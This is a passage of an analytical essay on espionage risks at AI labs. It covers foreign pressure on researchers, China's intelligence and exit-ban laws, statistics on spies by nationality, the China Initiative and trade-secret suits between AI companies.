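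No one has shown publicly that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that China denies it and that Reuters could not reach her for comment. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had never given her sensitive information about Nvidia (Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026)). Members of both parties distrusted his testimony, but their distrust is not evidence that she was a spy. 1news.az's *Senators grill Jensen Huang* cites an Al Jazeera report that US agencies have not determined whether she passed any information to Beijing.

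Alice Huang also asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for a job. He says she asked the last time he saw her, after the affair had ended and she had left Megaspeed, and told him that Nvidia's position in China "really needed to be enhanced" (The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says Alice Huang sought job*). According to a congressman quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel told House members that she wanted to handle the company's government relations in China and that she asked while Jensen Huang was travelling there with Trump. An intelligence service would like to have an asset in that job, but an executive who had recently left her company might also ask for it, so the request does little to settle whether she was an asset.

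If the US officials are right, a foreign service got close to an American citizen, whom rules about foreign staff would not have covered. Even if they are wrong, he hid from his board a relationship with a former executive of a major customer, and anyone who found out could have threatened to expose him. One case is not enough to tell whether citizens give in to pressure less often than foreigners do.

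Jensen Huang had both access to Nvidia's secrets and authority over the people who protect them. The changes he announced at the hearing include having the chief security officer report directly to him and having the board set up a committee on national security. The committee looks more useful, since a security officer would find it hard to investigate his own boss.

### Blackmail and pressure on relatives

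A blackmailer first needs a secret about the researcher, which he may learn from a lover, a colleague or a stolen mailbox. He then tells her what he knows and asks for something small. If she complies, he keeps the evidence, which is more damaging than the first secret because she could lose her job or be prosecuted. Anyone with something to hide is vulnerable to this, whatever their nationality. The employer may see no sign until the researcher misuses her access. She can take away much of the blackmailer's power by telling her employer about the secret.

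A government that gets into a researcher's mailbox might find material for blackmail. In February 2026 a group that the security firm Proofpoint links to China posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst for feedback on military uses of the company's model. From July the group posed as former US officials and invited experts to join a fictitious panel. In later messages it sent malware or tried to obtain passwords. The group targeted fewer than ten people, who worked on AI policy and not at labs (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted to learn how the US makes policy, but lab employees could receive the same kind of invitation.

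Pressure on relatives can begin politely. An official visits a researcher's parents and asks how their daughter is doing in California. On a later visit, he knows where she works and asks them to have her call him. When she does, he asks about her work. Even if he doesn't mention her father's pension or her brother's business, she worries about them.

A government's hold over a researcher depends more on where her relatives live than on her citizenship. Chinese officials can put pressure on a naturalised American through her parents in Chengdu, but would find it much harder to threaten a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto. The signs of such pressure are mostly in private phone calls, which a lab has no business monitoring. She might cancel a trip home or become anxious about one, but people do that for many reasons. The lab will usually learn of the pressure only if she reports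 it.

Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure employees after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The warning describes a possibility, and companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

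A government can also try to intimidate people in the United States who have no relatives in its territory. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, a data-analysis company that supports Ukraine. Investigators allege that he acted on instructions from the Russian government, according to Key4biz. This kind of intimidation gives the victim something to report to the police, unlike a private conversation between officials and the victim's parents.

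### Applicants under false identities

A government that cannot recruit an employee can try to get its own worker hired. The applicant uses a real person's details or invents some, builds a work history online and applies for a remote job. A more fluent colleague may take the interview for him. The company sends a laptop to an address in the country where he claims to live, and an accomplice there keeps it running so that he can log in from abroad and use whatever access comes with the job.

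North Korean IT workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of American companies, largely to earn money for their government. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who kept company laptops for these workers at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. The method requires a company that hires people it never meets, but no weakness in anyone already on the staff. It also leaves better evidence than recruitment through friendship or patriotism, such as a delivery address that doesn't match the application, remote-control software on the laptop, or a new colleague who always gives a reason for keeping his camera off.

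Anthropic wrote in its filing that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by people who apply for jobs under false identities. This passage is stronger evidence than the company's warning about pressure on staff because it describes something that has already happened. However, the sentence Constantin quotes doesn't name a country, and some applicants may have wanted only a salary. Anthropic (2025) had earlier reported that fraudsters were using AI to create false identities, so a convincing application is probably getting easier to produce.

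### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

A government can also order its citizens to help. People who claim that Chinese staff are a risk whatever their personal views usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask citizens for the necessary help. Article 7 makes no exception for citizens who live abroad, and Article 10 allows the agencies to operate outside China, so the duty can be read as applying to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco.

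Other provisions point to a weaker duty. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. Obstructing intelligence officers can lead to a warning, up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime, but the law sets no penalty for merely declining to help. In 2018, lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued on behalf of the telecoms company Huawei that the law did not apply to its subsidiaries and employees outside China.

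Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording mattered little. In his view, the Chinese authorities do not need a statute to pressure someone, and a person who refuses cannot count on a court for protection. This answers the lawyers convincingly, but it also weakens the popular argument from Article 7. If the authorities can apply pressure without the law, a lab can learn little from the law about which of its employees they could pressure.

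The legal duty and the practical pressure also fall on different people. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers in China, explain that a Chinese citizen who has settled abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. Article 7, by its wording, therefore does not cover a naturalised American, even if she is easy to threaten because her parents are in China. It still covers a Chinese citizen with no relatives, property or plans in China, who could refuse with few consequences. The reported evidence against Ding, a Chinese citizen, did not include an order from an intelligence service.

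### Travel controls and exit bans

Chinese officials have the most power over a researcher while she is in China. Other governments also monitor travel (the United States requires people with security clearances to report private trips abroad), but China has gone much further with AI staff at private companies.

Chinese state-owned enterprises have long held the passports of their senior executives. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff. That year the authorities also advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, but did not ban them from going. By May 2026, top AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report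 in The Straits Times. Officials decide who needs approval based on each person's importance to the country, so a researcher cannot tell from her job title whether she will need it. The authorities also reportedly barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta.

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Its unnamed sources did not know whether the requirement applied to everyone already on the list (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)).

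A separate order, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if he has violated rules on technology exports in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The order sets no time limit for this ban, whereas a ban on citizens who endangered national security through illegal acts abroad lasts six months to three years from their return. The authorities must normally give written reasons, but Article 6 allows them to keep silent if notice could affect national security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), so a traveller might first learn of the ban at the airport.

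China's internet regulator has said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers (Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). Song and Guan add that a person's occupation or employer alone is not a lawful ground for a ban. But they advise companies to review the case of any employee who plans to join an overseas competitor, and they ask whether even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the authorities can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). TIMEWELL (2026), a business column, had found no reported use of the technology ban by 6 November.

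The ban may soon cover more conduct. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain performance thresholds (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). Companies already have to register such exports while the ministry considers comments on the draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would exempt open-source technology and published research, which would protect much of what academics discuss but not the unpublished methods a rival lab would most want to learn.

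The technology ban in Order No. 841 does not cover foreign citizens, but China can still stop them from leaving. Two decrees from April 2026 allow exit bans on employees of foreign companies who help enforce foreign sanctions against China, according to The Jerusalem Post. In June, Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan. The US government says they are holding him improperly, while China says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law.

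| Control | Whom it affects | What it means for family visits and travel |
|---|---|---|
| Employer holds passports | Senior executives at state firms; reportedly some DeepSeek staff | She needs her employer's consent to visit relatives abroad, even in an emergency |
| Approval for each trip | Selected AI staff at private firms | A researcher who returns to China for such a job may be unable to leave for another one |
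| Approval for relatives' trips | Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives | A son or daughter studying abroad could go home for a holiday and miss the next term |
| Exit ban over technology exports | Chinese citizens who have violated the rules | A short visit home could become an indefinite stay if officials object to what she told a foreign employer |
| Exit ban over foreign sanctions | Employees of foreign companies | A lab's export-compliance staff take a risk by visiting, possibly even on a foreign passport |

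Travel approval rules give officials influence even if they approve every trip. A researcher in California whose husband runs a chip company in Shenzhen may need an official's goodwill each time he visits her, and the official can ask about her work while considering his application. The rules may also drive away some of the people China wants to keep. Bloomberg's reporters note that ambitious engineers may decide to go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be put on a list. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at bringing talent home, but that these returns might now be "one way journeys".

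## Does nationality show whom to distrust?

By June 2026, officials in the Trump administration had suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from the most capable AI models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. Such a ban has practical appeal because a lab can check an employee's nationality on her passport, but can't easily find out whether she has a debt or a grudge, or whether an official has visited her parents.

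Nationality is some evidence of espionage risk. People born abroad are about five times as likely as native-born Americans to be among the spies identified in the United States. But spies are so rare that a ban on foreign nationals would fall almost entirely on innocent people, and it would miss native-born spies, who make up a large share of those identified. A lab that still wants to use nationality has to consider what a particular post gives access to and whether another precaution would protect it better.

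### The case for using nationality

China can pressure its citizens through their relatives and exit bans in ways that a government like Canada's cannot. If a lab knows nothing else about a Chinese and a Canadian engineer of equal ability, it has some reason to think a foreign intelligence service could more easily pressure the Chinese engineer.

The thefts that American prosecutors allege have also tended to benefit China. In August 2020 the Department of Justice announced that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. These figures describe accusations, not convictions. Fang and Li (2021) report both in *Red Scare?*, although they criticise how the department chose its cases.

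A single theft can be worth a great deal. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, describes how the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched reports from East Germany's foreign intelligence service to the West German industries they came from. They estimated that without industrial espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower relative to West Germany's by the end of the Cold War. A relatively small number of high-quality reports accounted for most of the gain. Meyersson also thought that the stealing had stunted East Germany's own research, but that would not have reduced the losses of the companies it stole from.

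Someone can accept all this without believing that most Chinese researchers are disloyal. If a lab could lose its best model because one researcher in a thousand betrayed it, even a small difference in risk between two groups might be worth acting on. Data are needed to estimate how large the difference is and how much of the risk a ban would remove.

### Americans who spied against their own country

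The longest series of studies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US Department of Defense. In its fourth report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) used press accounts, books and other open sources to examine 209 American citizens. Most had been convicted, but she also included people who died, defected or struck a plea bargain if there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to.

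Of the 67 who started spying in 1990 or later, 23 (34 per cent) were naturalised citizens, up from 21 per cent among those who started before 1980. Naturalised citizens made up well under a tenth of the American population throughout the period, so they were clearly overrepresented. But the other 44 were born in the United States, so all 67 were citizens and a rule about foreign nationals would not have applied to any of them.

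Divided loyalties, in Herbig's sense of allegiance to another country or cause, were a motive for 30 of the 67, or 45 per cent. (Her summary gives 22 per cent, apparently because it counts motives rather than people, and many people had more than one.) Of the 30, 17 were naturalised and 13 native-born. Nationality would have given no reason to suspect Walter Kendall Myers, an American-born State Department analyst who spied for Cuba with his wife and told the court that they had wanted to help the Cuban people defend their revolution.

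The previous edition, from 2008, makes the security case look stronger. Loyalty to another country was the only or main motive in about half of its cases since 1990, compared with fewer than one in five before then, according to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*. But the Federation of American Scientists noted that 65 per cent of the spies since 1990 in that edition were native-born.

Herbig found little coercion. It played some part for seven of the people who started before 1980 and for very few who started later, and it has not been anyone's main motive since 1980. She attributes the decline to the end of the Iron Curtain, which had kept relatives within reach of communist governments, and to the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which removed a common basis for blackmail. This is some evidence against the idea that foreign services mostly work through threats. It is weaker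 evidence about China, which can still reach its citizens' relatives.

The sample is also a poor match for an AI lab's staff. It contains no foreign nationals, so it cannot show whether they spy more often than citizens do. Most people in it worked for the government or the armed forces, and many had passed a security check. Herbig does not say how many naturalised citizens had similar access but did not spy, which is needed to calculate their rate of spying.

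### Counting spies by birthplace

Nowrasteh's study does include foreign nationals. Nowrasteh, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as having spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were native-born and 12 were of unknown origin. He deliberately defined spies broadly. More than half of the people on his list had broken arms export laws, and many of those had supplied weapons to people in Mexico, probably drug cartels.

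Excluding the arms-export cases leaves 670 people, 374 born abroad and 296 born in the United States. On that count, the yearly chance of being identified as a spy was about one in 5.3 million for a foreign-born person and one in 25.8 million for a native-born American, a ratio of 4.8. For someone born in China, it was about one in 614,000, or 42 times the native-born rate. This is the strongest figure supporting the security case, though it is based on 121 people over thirty years.

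Both ratios could be much too high or much too low. Nowrasteh's foreign-born population includes everyone who arrived on a temporary visa, so a tourist who visits for a week counts as much as an engineer who stays for a decade. This may make foreign-born residents look safer than they are. On the other hand, Chinese immigrants are much more likely than other Americans to work in science and technology, where there are secrets to steal. Nowrasteh did not compare Chinese-born engineers with native-born engineers, but doing so would probably show a smaller gap.

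The number of people caught also depends on whom investigators look for. Nowrasteh found 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019, a rise that could reflect more spying, more investigation or both. He notes that American prosecutors rarely charged anyone with spying for Israel in the mid-1990s, although the government claimed there was a good deal of it. Relative to their numbers, people born in Canada, Britain, Japan and France appear on his list even less often than native-born Americans. Large numbers of tourists and lenient treatment of allies may explain some of that, but the pattern still suggests that "foreign national" is too broad a category to be much use in judging risk.

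A rule aimed only at people born in China would fit the data better, but it would still have missed 105 of the 276 people who spied for China or for buyers there, including Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer born in the United States. Of the 276, 171 (62 per cent) were born in China, 65 in the United States and 20 in Taiwan. Nowrasteh's text also gives a Chinese-born share of 66.7 per cent, but that figure includes Chinese-born people who spied for someone else.

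Ancestry is an even worse guide than birthplace, and a manager who becomes wary of Chinese names will also suspect Americans of Chinese descent. John Demers, who then ran the Justice Department's national security division, said that the Chinese government persistently tried to recruit American-born people of Chinese descent. Nowrasteh found five such people among his 583 native-born spies, or 0.9 per cent, which is slightly less than their share of the population. If Demers was right about the attempts, there is little sign in the known cases that they succeeded.

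Nowrasteh concludes that the danger does not justify a ban on travel and immigration from China, but that the government should keep excluding individuals who pose a threat. His conclusion concerns a whole country, where almost nobody has access to anything worth stealing. Many employees of an AI lab do have such access, so a lab cannot simply adopt his conclusion.

### Who is charged and who is convicted

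Prosecutors charged Ding under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The act also covers thefts that benefit a domestic rival, so its defendants resemble dishonest lab employees more closely than Herbig's spies do. Several studies have compared the outcomes of these cases, and all find that those against people with Chinese names fail more often.

Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, examined 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. He inferred each defendant's ethnicity from their full name because court records do not usually give it. Of those with Chinese names, 21 per cent were never proven guilty of espionage or any other serious crime, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. In these cases, a jury acquitted the defendant, prosecutors dropped the charges, or the defendant admitted only to making a false statement and received probation.

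*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), produced with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, extended the study to 276 defendants charged up to 2020. It found that 26 per cent of defendants with Asian names were not convicted of a serious crime, compared with 11 per cent, as before, of those with Western names. Those shares are at most about 34 and 15 people respectively. The report says that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused". Kim was more careful in the earlier study, where he wrote that a failure to convict does not necessarily mean the defendant was innocent, and that he could not rule out real differences in how often people of different origins commit the crime.

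The newer sample is also missing outcomes for 17 people who were charged but have not been tried because they were outside the reach of American courts. All but one were of Chinese descent, and some may be among the guiltiest people in the sample. But even if all 17 had been convicted, the failure rate for defendants with Asian names would still be well above 11 per cent.

To find out whether prejudice explains the gap, Fang and Li collected 253 cases up to June 2021, involving 384 people and 35 companies, and applied what economists call an outcome test. The test assumes that prosecutors bring charges whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold. If they use the same threshold for everyone, their weakest cases against Chinese suspects should fail about as often as their weakest cases against others. If they accept weaker evidence against Chinese suspects, more of those cases should fail.

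Courts dismissed charges against people with Chinese names more often than charges against other defendants, and juries acquitted them more often. Those convicted were guilty on fewer counts, although their indictments were harsher on average. The result held when Fang and Li looked only at borderline cases, and when they left out the 43 cases they had found through press releases. They also found that share prices reacted much less to a charge of stealing from a listed company if the accused was of Chinese descent. They take this as a sign that investors thought those thefts mattered less.

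This is good evidence that prosecutors handle Chinese suspects differently, but prejudice is only one possible explanation. Evidence and witnesses in China are hard to obtain, so cases with a Chinese link may fail more often even if prosecutors were just as confident at the start. Prosecutors may also add espionage counts to such cases, as they did with Ding, and those are harder to prove than theft. Fang and Li's working paper had not gone through peer review.

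Prosecutors accused 46 per cent of Kim's 276 defendants of stealing for people or organisations in China and 42 per cent of stealing for American ones. Employees who take a lab's methods to a domestic competitor are a large part of the problem, and a lab that watches only for foreign agents would overlook them.

(These studies overlap. Nowrasteh took many of his commercial cases from the same database of prosecutions that Kim discusses, and from Kim's own article, so his count does not confirm Kim's independently.)

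### What a ban would do in a lab of 3,000 people

Suppose a lab employs 2,000 citizens and 1,000 foreign nationals, and should expect three of them to be agents, people who secretly work for a foreign state. Suppose also that a foreign national is five times as likely as a citizen to be an agent. That ratio is close to the one in Nowrasteh's data, but the other numbers are invented, and three agents may be far too many or too few.

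If *p* is the chance that a given citizen is an agent, the chance for a given foreign national is 5*p*, and

2,000 × *p* + 1,000 × 5*p* = 3

This makes *p* three in 7,000, or about one in 2,300. For a foreign national the chance is about one in 470. The lab should expect about 2.1 agents among its foreign nationals and 0.9 among its citizens.

If the lab bars every foreign national, it removes about 71 per cent of the expected agents and about 998 innocent people. It then has 1,000 posts to fill. If it hires citizens who carry the same risk as its current ones, they add about 0.4 expected agents, and the reduction shrinks to 57 per cent. The chance that the lab still has at least one agent then falls from 95 per cent to about 72 per cent.

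A bigger difference in risk makes the ban more effective but barely fairer. If foreign nationals were twenty times as likely to be agents, barring them would remove 91 per cent of the expected agents, but 997 of the 1,000 people barred would still be innocent.

Now suppose the lab bars foreign nationals only from the twenty posts with access to the model weights. Foreign nationals hold seven of those posts, roughly in proportion to their share of the staff. The lab moves them to other work and replaces them with citizens.

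| Policy | Where agents are counted | Expected agents before | Expected agents after | Innocent people barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar all foreign nationals, leave posts empty | Whole lab | 3.0 | 0.9 | 998 |
| Bar all foreign nationals, hire citizens | Whole lab | 3.0 | 1.3 | 998 |
| Bar foreign nationals from weights posts, move citizens in | Twenty posts | 0.021 | 0.009 | 7 |

The narrow ban is no more accurate than the broad one. Each of the seven is as likely to be innocent as any other foreign national in the lab, and the lab will almost certainly have moved seven loyal people. But the narrow ban does far less harm, because the seven keep their jobs, and it protects what would be most damaging for the lab to lose.

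Suppose that losing the weights would cost $1 billion and that any agent in those posts would succeed in taking them. The narrow ban is then worth about $12 million, or $1.7 million for each person moved. A transfer would rarely cost that much, unless it made a brilliant engineer resign. If each agent in the lab does $100 million of damage, the broad ban is worth about $170,000 for each person excluded, which would probably not cover the cost of replacing a good researcher at a frontier lab. If the theft were much more expensive, even the broad ban could be worth its cost by this calculation, so the result depends heavily on guesses about damage.

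Agents would try to get into the twenty posts rather than spread evenly across the lab, which makes any protection there more valuable. If one of the twenty people in those posts is an agent, there is a 73 per cent chance that the agent is one of the seven foreign nationals and a 27 per cent chance that the agent is one of the thirteen citizens.

A precaution that applies to everybody may do more good than the ban. If the lab requires a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights, the rule covers all twenty people, and it does more good than the ban if it stops more than 58 per cent of thieves. If the lab did both and the approval rule stopped 90 per cent of thieves, the ban would do only a tenth as much good as it would alone. This seems to me the weakest part of the case for nationality rules, since their supporters usually compare them with doing nothing.

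Neither the narrow ban nor the approval rule does much to protect algorithmic secrets. If the three agents are spread evenly, nearly all of them work outside the twenty posts, where they can still learn methods.

### What happened under the China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a programme meant to find and prosecute people who stole American technology for China's benefit. The department also told prosecutors to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers in laboratories and universities.

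Nowrasteh identified 30 people in the United States whom the department had counted as part of the initiative by the end of 2019. Some had been charged before it began. Twenty-one were born in China, four in Taiwan, one in Hong Kong and four in the United States. None of the four Americans was of Chinese descent. For twelve of the 30, the main charge was economic espionage or conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The others faced charges including smuggling, acting as a foreign agent, visa fraud and filing a false tax return.

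The initiative later pursued many cases against academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or grants from American funding agencies. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the others were abroad and had never come before an American court, so the low share of convictions does not measure how often cases failed at trial.

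Several of the best-known academic cases failed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, stood trial on charges of hiding his links to a Chinese university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, saying they could no longer meet their burden of proof. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three of them and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024. Prosecutors had not charged any of the three with espionage.

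Other cases succeeded. A jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist who had become an American citizen, of stealing secret formulas for the coating inside drinks cans, partly to benefit the Chinese government. Another jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet-engine technology. Xu, who was extradited from Belgium, had worked from China, so no American employer could have kept him out by checking passports.

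In February 2022 the department ended the initiative. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said he had found no sign of racial prejudice in its decisions. But he said that grouping the cases under one name had contributed to a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department continued to prosecute Chinese espionage without the label.

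### What failed cases can and cannot prove

Defenders of the initiative can fairly reply to these figures that prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, often without using classified evidence, and that a competent spy leaves little for them to find. Dropping a case for lack of proof does not show that the suspect was innocent, let alone that China was not spying. Ding, for example, had taken Google's documents even though the espionage counts against him failed.

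The reply does not fit every case, though. In May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University and a naturalised American, for allegedly sending China the plans of a secret device called a pocket heater. The plans turned out to be for a different device whose design was already public, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Here the evidence contradicted the accusation. Wen Ho Lee's case is harder to classify. Prosecutors charged the Los Alamos physicist with 59 counts in 1999 and kept him in solitary confinement for nine months, then let him go after he pleaded guilty to mishandling data. (Both cases predate the initiative.)

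Anyone who treats every acquittal as a spy who got away makes the theory impossible to refute. The failed cases don't show how many spies there are, so they are no evidence that a particular Chinese colleague is one. A lab can limit someone's access without a criminal conviction, but it should have a reason specific to that person, such as an undisclosed job or unexplained copying. Just Security argues for this approach, with decisions based on the individual's contacts and conduct.

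### Scientists who thought about leaving

Most scientists of Chinese descent in the United States never came under investigation, but many of them changed their behaviour. In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, ran the survey, and frightened or angry scientists may have been more willing to answer.

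A 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 compared scientists of Chinese descent with other scientists. Among those who were not American citizens, about 42 per cent of the scientists of Chinese descent said that FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay, compared with about 7 per cent of the others. General complaints about academic life in America cannot explain a gap that large.

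Researchers who think about leaving may not go, and Sheehan and Zhuang's figures suggest that relatively few Chinese-educated AI researchers did. Xie and colleagues found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose after 2018, but the pandemic and better offers from China probably contributed. A university professor who fears the FBI is also in a different position from an engineer with valuable shares in an AI company. Still, even a modest rise in departures would hurt a lab that depends on Chinese-educated researchers for much of its talent, particularly since China is the main alternative destination.

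Suspicion also harms security, because labs rely on employees to report approaches by foreign services. Kim argued in 2018 that prosecutions for small misstatements discourage loyal Asian Americans from speaking to investigators. When investigators asked Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, when she had last seen a former classmate, she answered "I think, 2011". The correct year was 2012, and prosecutors charged her with making a false statement. They later dropped all the charges, but she still lost her job. A lab employee who knows about her case may decide not to report an odd message from an official in Beijing.

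### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, is the best-known example of the harm that exclusion can do. He came to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and worked on American military research during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. The following year the government withdrew his security clearance because it believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

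He could not do much of his work without a clearance, and he decided to go to China. Officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. The government then began proceedings to deport him but also kept him from leaving, so that what he knew would go out of date. The United States let him go in 1955, during negotiations with China over Americans held there. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

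Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who later became its secretary, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Gary Locke, a former ambassador to China, quotes him in a letter introducing Kim's 2021 report and uses the story as a warning about the China Initiative. But Kimball saw a danger as well as an injustice in the case. He had at first wanted to keep Qian from leaving because Qian knew too much.

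Qian's case is an imperfect test of a nationality rule. He was accused over his politics, although his origin probably counted against him too. People also retell the story because it ended so badly for the United States. Nobody knows whether he would have stayed if he had kept his clearance, and China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps later.

The case does show that a person who loses access keeps what he has already learned. American officials could hold Qian for five years while his knowledge aged. An AI lab that dismisses a Chinese researcher because of her passport cannot keep her in California, and a rival could hire her while the methods she remembers are still new.

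## How should recruits from a rival lab or state be handled?

Strictly speaking, a defector is a recruit who has recently left a rival state's programme, such as an engineer from a Chinese government laboratory who takes a job in California. More loosely, the word also covers people who have left a rival company. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, Bloomberg's reporters apply it to the hundreds of Apple employees who went to OpenAI.

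A lab that hires someone from a rival lab or state faces three risks. The recruit may still be working for the side they claim to have left, may bring secrets that their new lab cannot lawfully use, and may later leave with the new lab's secrets.

The most likely problem with hiring from a rival company is a lawsuit over what the recruit brought with him. If he comes from a rival state, the lab has more reason to suspect that he is a spy, because intelligence services do plant people. His old employer's methods may also be state secrets or controlled exports in his home country, and a Chinese engineer who explains them to his new colleagues may risk an exit ban, even if American law allows him to share them.

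### Why California relies on trade-secret law

In a non-compete agreement, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California treats these agreements as void, with narrow exceptions, such as for someone who sells a business. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, points out in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that OpenAI broke no California law merely by hiring hundreds of people from Apple. Taking confidential documents and using them would be a different matter. Since employers cannot keep people from leaving, trade-secret lawsuits are their main legal protection, as Biermann (2026), in *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene*, explains. (Other places allow more. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain to stay out of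 work for up to a year.)

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company that sues must show that it owns a trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant acquired it by improper means or disclosed or used it without consent. A judge can order someone not to use a secret, but the act does not let the judge bar them from a job merely because of what they know.

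A researcher may take his general skill and experience to a rival but not his old lab's specific secrets. In AI research, the two can be very hard to tell apart. If he avoids an idea because it failed at his old lab, his new colleagues may never notice. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls proof of use one of the thorniest questions in such cases.

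### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of stealing xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI claimed that the secrets could save competitors billions of dollars. It said its precautions included background checks, security training and encrypted devices (PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*). If the accusation is true, these precautions did not stop an employee with ordinary access from copying the code.

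On 2 September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI that involved generative AI (Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025)). Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue an order but feared that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself, since he also faced a criminal investigation. Li never started work at OpenAI.

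xAI then sued OpenAI itself over the conduct of eight former employees. In its complaint, it said that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link, apparently to a cloud storage location, and that the next day Li uploaded source code to a cloud account. But the account was Li's own. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), the company's lawyers said that the link led only to recruitment paperwork. xAI also accused Jimmy Fraiture, who did join OpenAI, of copying code. By xAI's own account, though, he deleted it from his personal device while on garden leave, a period when an employee who is leaving still draws a salary but stays away from work.

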